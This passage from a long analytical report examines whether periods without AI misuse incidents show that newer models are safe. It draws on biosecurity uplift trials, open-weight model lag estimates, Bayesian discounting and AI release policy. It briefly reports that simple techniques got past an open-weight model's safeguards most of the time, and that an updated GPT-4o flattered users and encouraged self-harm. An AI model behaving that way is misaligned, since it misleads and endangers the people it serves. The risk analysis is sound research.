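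Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

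A fall of much more than a third would be hard to justify, even after such a surprise. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and attacks by experts and states as well as by novices. It was also about 2028, when people would have better models than those of mid-2025. Someone who attributed half of the 0.3 percent to novices using AI could have cut that half by two thirds and still ended up at 0.2 percent.

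The forecasters also said how the results of a future trial would change their estimates of the outbreak risk. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, their median estimate would be 0.7 percent. If half of the AI group succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. Because they gave these answers in advance, they will find it harder to explain away an alarming or reassuring result.

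The forecasters did not expect the alarming result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7 percent if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. They had overestimated the group's success in 2025, so they may have overcorrected. In the ten-step model, the success rate can rise quickly once the hardest steps become easier, which suggests that extrapolating slow growth from a low rate is risky.

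### Novices or experts

Some critics think that trials with novices test the wrong people. Members of Aum Shinrikyo had scientific training, and the main suspect in the American anthrax attacks of 2001, Bruce Ivins, worked in biodefence. Experts know what to ask a model and can tell when an answer is wrong, so they should benefit from better models first. A trial may therefore find that novices still can't do dangerous work years after experts have started getting dangerous help from models.

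A model of attackers' abilities gives the critics some support. *Who Should We Fear More* finds that when an attack takes many steps, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely perpetrators. Suppose one expert has a 90 percent chance of completing each step, and each of 1,000 novices has a 40 percent chance. If an attack takes ten steps, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.35 for the expert and 0.10 for all the novices together. If it takes five, the expected number is 0.6 for the expert and about ten for the novices.

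The reply is that AI could make the biggest difference among novices. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and the money for an attempt, compared with about 20 million science graduates. He thinks about 20 percent of the doctorate holders could already make a known virus in a laboratory, but only 1 percent of the graduates. Multiplying his central estimates together gives doctorate holders about 70 percent of expected successful releases today. In his scenario with much more helpful AI, their share falls to less than a fifth because so many more graduates would be capable.

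Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. Experts are the larger concern while the work is hard, and novices become the larger concern if AI makes it easy. A trial with novices is a good way to find out whether that change has begun, but not how much AI already helps experts.

Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with beginners. In his METR essay, Righetti notes that expert teams are difficult to recruit, that success at original research is difficult to define, and that work with possible military uses needs closer oversight. Experts also vary in skill much more than beginners do. Researchers could address this by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, and comparing each expert's two results. A difference in skill between two groups would then not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

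*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that the benefit from AI may depend on how much people already know, and that experts in neighbouring fields could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguish routine laboratory skills from expert judgement in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a 2026 essay written with four colleagues. They argue that people can learn basic techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure can take years. They consider inexperience a weak defence because they think the simplest routes to harm require only basic skills.

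The 2025 trial gives mixed evidence on how much the unwritten skills of laboratory work hold novices back. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, far more than people who stress those skills would expect. But fewer than one in five assembled the DNA, even though the laboratory supplied every material they needed. Basic skills may be hard to combine even when each is easy to learn.

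If Jia and colleagues are right that routine skill is a weak barrier, the lack of attacks so far is due more to how few people want to commit one. AI that teaches routine skills would then add less risk than many people fear. AI that supplied expert judgement would be more worrying, because people take years to acquire it. The best participants for a trial of whether AI can supply that judgement would be biology graduates who have the basic skills but can't yet work out why an experiment has failed.

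## Whether silence about one model carries over to the next

By the time a quiet period has lasted long enough to be informative, developers have usually released stronger models. The Active Site trial, in which AI gave novices no significant advantage in the laboratory, used models from mid-2025. People who cite it in December 2026 mostly want to know about models released a year after the ones it tested.

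A quiet period is evidence about the models people could use during it. It justifies confidence about their successors only if whatever kept things quiet is still in place when those successors are released.

### Choosing the reference class

Anyone who estimates a probability from past cases has to decide which cases are relevant, and different choices can give very different answers. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. An insurer assessing a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons may have plenty of data on 60-year-olds, less on 60-year-old smokers and almost none on those who also run marathons. The last group is most like the customer but too small to give a reliable figure.

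Suppose developers have released 20 widely used language models and none has led to a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk, we could be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 14 percent. But perhaps only two of the 20 could build a complete cyberattack, as the next one can. If we use only those two as the reference class, the limit rises to 78 percent. Both calculations are correct, and we can't choose between the classes using mathematics alone.

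Whether earlier quiet periods are evidence about a new model depends on why they were quiet. If nobody caused a catastrophe because hardly anyone wanted to, the models' abilities made little difference, and all 20 releases are relevant to the next one. If 18 of the models weren't capable enough to help cause one, those 18 releases are no evidence about a model that is. Lambert used the broad class of earlier releases when he recalled that the alarms about GPT-2 and GPT-4 "came and went", though he found the argument harder to apply to Mythos.

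### Causes that outlast a model

Some causes of quiet have little to do with how good the models are. Very few people want to start an epidemic, and those who do still need equipment and materials that suppliers may refuse to sell them. Voters have limited time and mostly settled loyalties, however many fake videos campaigns make. A better model leaves these obstacles roughly unchanged, so silence that depends on them should carry over fairly well to the next model.

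A quiet period can also result from faults in the models or in how people use them. A model may give wrong advice, lose track of a long task, or be useful only to someone who already knows what to ask. Developers work hard to fix all of these problems because they hinder legitimate customers as much as criminals. A quiet period that depends on them can therefore end with the next release, even if nobody designed that release with misuse in mind.

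The two kinds of cause can overlap. A more reliable model, for example, could also encourage more people to attempt a biological attack. A model that can see what someone is doing wrong may also partly replace a teacher, so the need for hands-on skill may become less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The top scores rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months. Laboratory work is harder than assembling furniture, and the photographs came from only three builds, but models are improving too quickly at this kind of task for their current weakness to justify long-term confidence.

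Some faults remained in late 2026. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory work up to a decision and asked them what to do next. The 20 tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, and biologists had checked them all. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which reflected what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

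A novice whose experiment has failed needs this kind of judgement, so the result is a reason to expect some of the quiet about biology to last a little longer. It may not last much longer, because the agents showed that they already had the relevant knowledge when they were given one-sentence hints. Developers may be able to teach a model to use what it knows without making it much more capable overall.

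### Why novices failed to assemble the DNA

Some people thought the Active Site trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can learn from text, which would be a lasting obstacle. Others thought the mid-2025 models just weren't good enough. The trial's headline result fits both readings, because it shows how many people finished but not why the others failed.

Researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American research organisation, went back to the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Their paper, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), concentrated on the task of assembling DNA. Before starting the manual work, participants had to pick the right pieces from a bank of 17 DNA fragments and choose a suitable method for joining them. They could work out both choices from the fragments' sequences,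 entirely on a computer, so this was where AI should have been most likely to help.

In the AI group, 60 of the 77 people requested materials for this task. The original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, yet only 12 people produced the right DNA. So it looked as though 44 people had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

However, many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of which were the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which fragments each person had used in their last attempt.

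| People in the AI group | Original count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong fragments | 4 | 27 |
| Right fragments but wrong method | – | 4 |
| Could have succeeded at the bench | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked however skilled they were, and the other 17 had a workable plan. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The models had often recommended the wrong fragments or method, and developers can fix that fault.

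The 41 percent is probably too high an estimate for the other 31, because people who chose the right fragments may have been more careful in general, and some of the 31 would also have made mistakes at the bench. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. The real number would probably have been between 12 and 25.

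Better advice on this one task would also have had a limited effect on the whole workflow. Only about 14 people in the AI group produced the harmless virus, which was another of the three core tasks. Even if all 14 had also assembled the DNA, 18 percent of the group would have completed the core tasks, compared with the 5 percent who did. More people could have completed them only if the time saved on DNA assembly had helped them produce the virus.

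These counts cover only people with AI, so they don't show that AI made anyone's choice of fragments worse. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but the reanalysis shows that requests poorly predicted what people later used.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models made. The older models were also much less reliable when people asked their questions badly. This second finding may matter more for novices, who often don't know which details a model needs. Both findings are reasons to give the trial's reassuring result less weight when judging 2026 models.

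They don't show that a new trial would find a large benefit. One problem is that a newer model tends to look good on an older model's mistakes. If two models each answer 70 percent of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, the second will correctly answer about 70 percent of the questions the first got wrong, which would look like a large improvement even though the two are equally good. The 2026 models are stronger, so this effect can't fully explain the improvement, but it could exaggerate it.

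Participants would also have to follow the better advice, physically carry it out and then get through the next task, where the new models may make mistakes that nobody has looked for yet. People without AI might also do better next time, since they could find more and better instructions online. The size of the benefit depends on the difference between the two groups.

Nobody can settle this quickly. The first trial took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026). Its last session was in August 2025, the results came out in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November, when the models were well over a year old. Trial results go out of date just as quiet periods do, although a trial leaves records that researchers can search for the cause.

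### Written tests from 2024 to 2026

Researchers can test people much faster on written and computer-based tasks, and one reassuring result from these studies has already failed to carry over.

In early 2024, RAND published a study in which 36 people, working in small teams, planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Compared with the internet-only teams, those with one model produced slightly better plans and those with the other slightly worse ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. At about the same time, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but these differences weren't significant either.

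Anthropic found larger effects in 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 notably helped novices in its trials plan how to acquire biological weapons. This was part of the reason Anthropic put Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which describes these trials, notes that some earlier studies had only 8 to 10 participants. Later in 2025, people with doctoral-level knowledge of biology scored 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone on a written task about reconstructing a virus.

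In its 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 people at that level. They scored an average of 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a significant difference, but the assessors did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

The *LLM Novice Uplift* study, by researchers at the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, tested 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. It reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, but that figure seems to be an odds ratio, since its confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87, is for one. Adjusted accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

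The study's design makes the result less certain than it looks. Ten people without a scientific background did the multiple-choice and short written tasks, alternating between AI and no AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one coding or long-form task each. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

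On the longest virology task, people with AI scored 0.53 and people without it scored 0.58, with no real difference between the groups. The researchers had given all participants the paper describing the method but had not given it to the models, and they had accidentally left out a required part of the instructions. They suspect AI would have helped most with finding the paper, which participants no longer had to do. If so, AI may help people who already have the right document less than the overall figure suggests.

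The studies differ too much to treat the change from RAND's null result in 2024 to the large effects of 2026 as a trend. Participants ranged from novices to people with doctorates. RAND's participants had trouble with models that refused to answer, whereas OpenAI supplied a research version that refused less. Some researchers rated whole attack plans, while others counted correct answers to narrow questions.

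Even the ratios aren't directly comparable, because the highest possible ratio depends on the starting score. People who score 0.37 out of 1 without AI can do at most 2.7 times as well with it, whereas people who start at 5 percent could in principle do 20 times as well. In the Scale AI study, AI made novices 5.4 times as accurate on a virology test and about four times as accurate on a test about human pathogens, but the gain in percentage points was larger on the second test (31 compared with 23).

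Still, the studies show that AI was helping people with written biology tasks within about two years of the 2024 results, so anyone who inferred from those results that it would not was wrong. Better models are the most likely reason, though the later tasks may also make larger effects easier to find. Giving similar people the same test with each new generation of models would come closest to a fair comparison.

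The Scale AI study used models about as old as those in the Active Site trial, yet only the written tests showed a large benefit. Hands-on work explains part of the difference, but the models also often failed at choosing DNA fragments, which was a computer task. The novices in the laboratory had to turn the problem into a clear question themselves, whereas a written test starts with one. If newer models handle poorly posed questions better, laboratory results may move closer to those of the written tests.

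### How long open models stay behind

We can partly predict when a record for open-weight models will go out of date, because hosted models usually reach a given level of capability first. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

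The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading hosted model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. Another check is the average gap in scores, which was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch found that the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap corresponds to about seven months of progress.

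How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave the lag in its title for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks. The UK AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found a shorter lag for general ability. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

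Suppose open-weight models lag the best hosted models by four months and have had a quiet year. In about four months, people will probably be able to download a model as good as today's best hosted one. On average, the quiet year reflects open-weight models from six months ago, which were about as good as the best hosted models from ten months ago. The models about to become freely available are therefore about ten months ahead of those the record covers. At 14 points a year, that is a difference of nearly 12 points, about one and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

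The true lag may be longer than these estimates. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, where their developers can tune them to the questions. Developers of hosted models also leave some of their strongest models unreleased. If the lag is longer, a quiet record stays current for longer, and researchers have more time to test hosted models for abilities that downloadable models will soon have.

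If safeguards were the reason for a quiet period with hosted models, that period is a poor guide to what will happen when open-weight models catch up, because the protection disappears once an open-weight model has the same ability. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. None of those techniques worked against the protected Claude models.

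The delay can make an open release safer, though. For months, only selected defenders had Mythos, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Criminals with GLM-5.3 could no longer attack the flaws that defenders had repaired. A quiet period after GLM-5.3 would therefore be weak evidence about a similar release without such a head start.

Fast turnover among models also makes it hard to gather evidence about any one of them. If misusers take an average of two years to adopt a model, and a better one replaces it after four months, observing it for those four months provides only about as much evidence as ten days would if every misuser had already adopted it. But misusers don't normally have to start from scratch with each model. Someone who has built a fraud operation around one open-weight model can often swap in the next within a day, so the record of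 AI-assisted fraud as a whole should be more informative than the record of any one model.

### A discount for old silence

One can adjust for all this by counting each old quiet month as only a fraction of a month:

value of an old quiet month = incident rate expected from the old models ÷ incident rate expected from the new one

Both rates have to come from the same hypothesis about how dangerous the new model is. If a hypothesis implies two incidents a year from the new model but only half an incident a year from the old ones, a quiet month with the old models counts as a quarter of a quiet month with the new one. If better models don't affect the cause of the quiet, the two rates are equal and the month counts in full. If the old models couldn't do the job at all, the month doesn't count.

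For example, suppose that observers have seen no incidents involving open-weight models for 24 months, that they notice half of all incidents, and that everyone who will misuse the models is already active. An analyst wants to assess the open-weight model that will match today's hosted models in four months. The analyst thinks this model is equally likely to lead to 2 incidents a year or 0.1. In either case, the analyst thinks the rate has been doubling every six months as models improve.

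When the new model comes out, the most recent quiet month will be about four months old and count as 2^(−4/6), or 0.63, of a month. The earliest will be about 28 months old and count as 0.04 of a month. Together, the 24 months count as about 5.1 months. If the high rate is correct, observers should have seen 2 × 0.5 × 5.1/12, or about 0.43 incidents, and the chance of silence was 65 percent. If the low rate is correct, the chance of silence was 98 percent. The probability of the high rate therefore falls from 50 to 40 percent. It would have fallen to 13 percent if the analyst had counted all 24 months in full.

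Often the analyst won't know whether the cause of the quiet will last. If better models are as likely to remove that cause as to leave it unchanged, the probability of the high rate falls to about 30 percent. As with an uncertain detection probability, the correct method is to average the chances of silence. Averaging the months instead gives 24 percent, which is too low.

With a doubling time of six months, starting to watch earlier would hardly have helped. Even a quiet century would count for less than five and a half months, because nearly all of its value as evidence would come from the last two or three years.

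The weak point is the doubling time, which nobody has measured for any serious kind of misuse. We can't derive it from Epoch's index, because a 14-point gain has no fixed effect on the number of attacks. If an attack takes many steps, a modest improvement at each step can multiply the number of successes, and assuming a smooth doubling time would then give too much weight to quiet periods after earlier releases. Repeating the same laboratory trial with each generation of models would be the best way to measure how quickly the obstacles are disappearing.

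As with a long adoption lag, anyone could dismiss a quiet record by assuming a short enough doubling time, but they should then expect more incidents later. If the new model starts at 2 incidents a year and the rate keeps doubling every six months, about 4.3 incidents should occur in the first year after its release, and observers should notice about two of them. The chance of another quiet year would be 11 percent. If that year is quiet, an analyst who began it at 40 percent should end it at about 8 percent.

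## Precautions and policy during a quiet period

Companies and governments have often already spent money on preventing misuse of a capability by the time people ask why there has been so little of it. If a precaution works, the harm doesn't happen, and people may then conclude that the precaution was unnecessary, which is called the preparedness paradox. Precautions may explain part of the quiet after the PHP flaws of October 2026, when the alarm made organisations hurry to repair their servers.

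### The year-2000 problem

For decades, programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many programs would have treated 2000 as 1900. The research company Gartner estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated.

The year 2000 computer bug was a real flaw. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. In Sheffield, a hospital computer with the bug miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff discovered the error in May 2000, months after most people had stopped worrying about the bug.

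But some of the effort was probably wasted. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States or Britain and had few serious problems. An estimated 1.5 million small American businesses made no repairs. On the first working day of 2000, the federal agency for small businesses received about 40 calls reporting computer trouble, roughly the usual number. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that waiting and repairing whatever broke would have been enough for most systems.

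These comparisons have weaknesses. Countries that prepared less also relied less on computers, and they could buy software that American companies had already repaired. A small shop could also survive a broken program for a day, which a bank could not. Repairs were probably essential for some systems and excessive for many others. The evidence for this came from the faults that programmers found and from organisations that hadn't prepared, since the quiet alone could not have shown it.

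### Two explanations for the same silence

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a danger is real. If it is real, it would cause three reported incidents a year on average without precautions, and if it isn't, there would be none. A year with no reported incidents would lower the probability that the danger is real to 5 percent if no precautions were in place, but only to 43 percent if precautions prevented nine in ten incidents.

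Usually nobody knows how well the precautions work. If they are equally likely to prevent nine incidents in ten or none at all, a silent year lowers the probability of danger to 28 percent. It also raises the probability that the precautions are effective, if the danger is real, to 94 percent. A silent year is therefore evidence both for the view that there was no danger and for the view that the precautions worked.

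A quiet period with precautions in place is poor evidence of how much misuse there would be without them. This matters most to someone who wants to remove the precautions, because they need to know how much misuse would follow.

### Chatbot safeguards, elections and DNA orders

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with stronger safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help people make biological weapons, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*. Nobody has since reported a biological attack that used one of these models, but such attacks were already so rare that we would expect no reports of one whether or not the safeguards worked.

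Safeguards can't fully explain a quiet period. According to the same update, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. Safeguards of that quality may stop most casual misusers, and repeated attempts may get an account banned, but a few determined people would probably get through. If there were many determined people, a long quiet period would be surprising even with the safeguards.

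AI companies also restricted their chatbots before the 2024 elections. Google stopped its chatbot from answering many questions about elections, and OpenAI blocked its image generator from depicting real politicians. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT had rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates and President Biden in the month before the election.

The refusals prevented at most that many deceptive pictures, and probably far fewer, because many people must have wanted a joke or repeated a request. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok provides a better test, because from August 2024 it made pictures of the candidates with few restrictions. People made plenty of them, but researchers still found little sign that AI fakes had affected the result. The limits at OpenAI and Google were therefore probably not the main reason for the quiet, though they may have spared some voters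 wrong answers about where and when to vote.

Many companies that make DNA to order compare orders with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening can stop an attacker regardless of which AI model they used, if any. But in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed test orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's approval, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Screening with gaps that large can't have blocked many competent buyers. It may still have deterred some, because a would-be attacker doesn't know which orders a company will report to the police.

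In each case, we would learn more from records of what the precaution stopped than from the quiet itself. If DNA companies had investigated every suspicious order and found only legitimate laboratories, that would be evidence that few people were trying to buy DNA for an attack. If they had found several would-be attackers, it would seem that we had narrowly avoided an attack.

### Open-weight models as a comparison

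People who misuse open-weight models don't have to get past a developer's monitoring or account bans. If those safeguards were preventing a lot of misuse of hosted models, we would expect to see that misuse with equally capable open-weight models.

The release of open-weight models has led to misuse for sexual images, which offenders mostly make with altered versions of these models, but it has not led to biological attacks. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that powerful open-weight models are implicated in many misuse incidents, but it gives no example of a mass-casualty attack. This is some evidence that safeguards on hosted models aren't the only thing preventing such an attack.

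Open-weight models are only a partial comparison for hosted ones. They are usually some months behind, and their developers can't see how people use them. Misusers can also choose between the two kinds, and some may prefer a hosted model because it is better or easier to use. Open-weight models also have some precautions. For example, OpenAI filtered material about biological hazards out of the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Most importantly, DNA screening, software repairs and banks' fraud checks protect people from misuse of both kinds of model.

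Suppose a hosted model, if dangerous, would lead to three reported incidents a year without its safeguards. An open-weight model that is half as useful to misusers, and whose misuse is an eighth as likely to be reported, would then lead to an expected 0.19 reports a year. A year without reports from the open-weight model would therefore lower the probability that the hosted model is dangerous without its safeguards only from 50 to 45 percent.

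### A decision that nobody can reverse

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this case with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If somebody had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made users switch to it. Websites can stop offering a model, which hinders casual misusers, but anyone who has a copy can keep it and pass it on.

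If a developer delays publishing a model's weights, people lose the use of the model in the meantime, but the developer can still decide later whether to publish the weights.

Suppose a new model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous and would be useful for two years. If it is dangerous, misuse costs $500 million a month for as long as people can use it. Legitimate users gain $40 million a month from a hosted version and $60 million from an open-weight one, which they can study, adapt and run on private data. If a hosted model is dangerous, the developer notices and withdraws it after two months. The developer can also spend three months testing the model before release. The tests catch three in four dangerous models but also fail one in ten harmless ones, and the developer never releases a model that fails.

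| Expected benefit minus expected harm | Release now | Test for three months first |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | $866 million | $707 million |
| Open-weight model | $840 million | $962 million |

For example, releasing the weights now brings benefits of 24 × $60 million, or $1.44 billion. The expected harm is 5 percent of 24 × $500 million, or $600 million, which leaves an expected net benefit of $840 million. Testing first gives up three months of benefits and sometimes blocks a harmless model, but it avoids most of the expected harm.

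The developer should therefore release the hosted model immediately but test the open-weight one before releasing it, even though the probability of danger is the same for both. With these figures, testing is worthwhile if that probability is above about 3.6 percent for the open-weight model, or about 23 percent for the hosted one.

A quiet period with similar models can change this decision if it was informative enough. In the earlier example of a dangerous model with 2 incidents a year and a safer one with 0.1, a year without reported incidents had a likelihood ratio of 0.91 when detection was poor and adoption slow. This would lower the probability from 5 to 4.6 percent, so the developer should still test. With perfect detection and immediate adoption, the ratio was 0.15, which would lower the probability to 0.8 percent, and the developer could then publish the weights without the tests.

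The example doesn't justify withholding models indefinitely. Never releasing the weights gives up all the benefits, and it is better than releasing them now only if the probability of danger is above 12 percent. Waiting three months without testing is worth $735 million, less than releasing immediately, because the developer loses three months of benefits and learns nothing.

The developer could also host the model for three months and publish the weights if no misuse appears. If the developer would always notice a dangerous model in that time, this option would be worth $1.27 billion, more than any option in the table. If the developer would notice only one dangerous model in four, the value would fall to about $900 million, and the tests would be the better choice. A quiet trial period is therefore useful only if misuse would start quickly and the developer would notice it.

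The results depend heavily on the assumed harm. If misuse cost ten times as much, testing the open-weight model would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.3 percent, and few quiet periods could show that the probability is lower than that. They also depend on counting a dollar lost by a victim as equal to a dollar gained by a user, which many people would reject.

### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

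The example also assumes that misusers couldn't simply use another model. If someone else has already published an equally capable one, withholding this one prevents little harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this idea of marginal risk. It asks analysts to take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
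2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the additional risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six may still be right, but they had not shown that open models increased the risk. In Kapoor and colleagues' own analysis, the marginal risk was considerable for sexual images made without consent but low for automated searches for software flaws. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find such flaws.

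That judgement relied partly on a quiet period and was soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that by July 2026 new models had increased the number of real flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. This doesn't refute the framework, because Kapoor and colleagues had explicitly assumed that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. A reader in 2026 can therefore see which part of the analysis needs redoing.

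They also say that developers can't use the framework alone to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the risks with the benefits of release or account for what people lose if the model is withheld. It also leaves out dangers nobody has thought of.

The main objection is about the baseline, as it was when OpenAI compared each version of GPT-2 with the previous one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates two baselines for judging a new model: the world before modern AI and the most dangerous models already available. If developers use only the second, every release can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. For example, if each release multiplies the yearly chance of a disaster by 1.1, ten releases raise it from 1 percent to 2.6 percent.

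Competition can make this worse. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that some companies' safety policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. This is risky because the company may misjudge the competitor's model, and because some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of people who use poorly protected models. One careless company could also cause several others to lower their standards at once.

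A forum post called *marginal risk is bs* rejects the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its example is a laboratory with security so poor that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic, or 11 percent over a year. If nine other laboratories have equally poor security, adding this one raises the total chance over a year only from 66 to 70 percent. Its marginal risk looks smaller because the others are unsafe too.

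The analogy works well for accidents, since each laboratory can have its own, but less well for misuse, since an attacker who already has one good model may gain almost nothing from a second. A developer should therefore find out whether its model would give misusers something new or only replace models they already have. A limit on total risk also makes sense, so that a long series of small increases can't continue indefinitely. Setting that limit is harder because, as GovAI notes, marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk.

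### Monitoring instead of restricting

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Department of Commerce, had to choose a policy for open-weight models while the evidence was thin. It considered restricting the weights, monitoring the models while preparing to respond, or accepting or promoting openness. In July 2024, it recommended monitoring and wrote that the government should not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time" (NTIA, 2024).

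In passages quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), NTIA said that current evidence was a poor guide to what future models could do, and that the marginal risks and benefits were extremely difficult to quantify. It did not claim that the models were safe, and it therefore wanted the government to improve the evidence first.

This was a reasonable policy for the models of 2024, but it depends on the government being able to detect misuse and respond in time. Misuse is difficult to detect with open-weight models. Because nobody can recall the weights, a response would mostly protect people from later models or help them defend themselves against the one already released.

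US policy has since continued to favour open models. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows the government to examine certain models up to 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework the White House showed companies in August leaves out American open-weight models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), companies submit models voluntarily, and the tests are for proprietary American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities. The government may review open-weight models later if their capabilities jump.

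The government tests the hosted models, which companies could still withdraw, and exempts the open-weight ones, which they couldn't. The expected-cost example suggests doing the opposite. The exemption is easier to defend while American open-weight models are well behind the best hosted ones, because the government can learn from testing hosted models what the open ones will soon be able to do. That defence fails if the gap closes or if nobody acts on the test results.

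Ending the exemption would not solve the whole problem either. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer ones. But according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026), a White House list of 15 critical technologies in August left out open-weight AI. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* whether a government could even implement a ban.

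The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects arrives slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report does not recommend a policy.

The evidence during a quiet period may be thin for the same reasons that make waiting risky, such as slow detection or slow adoption, yet people often treat the quiet as a reason to wait. Major laws typically take years to write and put into effect, which adds to the delay. If the rate of misuse doubled every six months, a law that took two years would take effect when the rate was 16 times as high as when the government started work on it.

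### What false alarms cost

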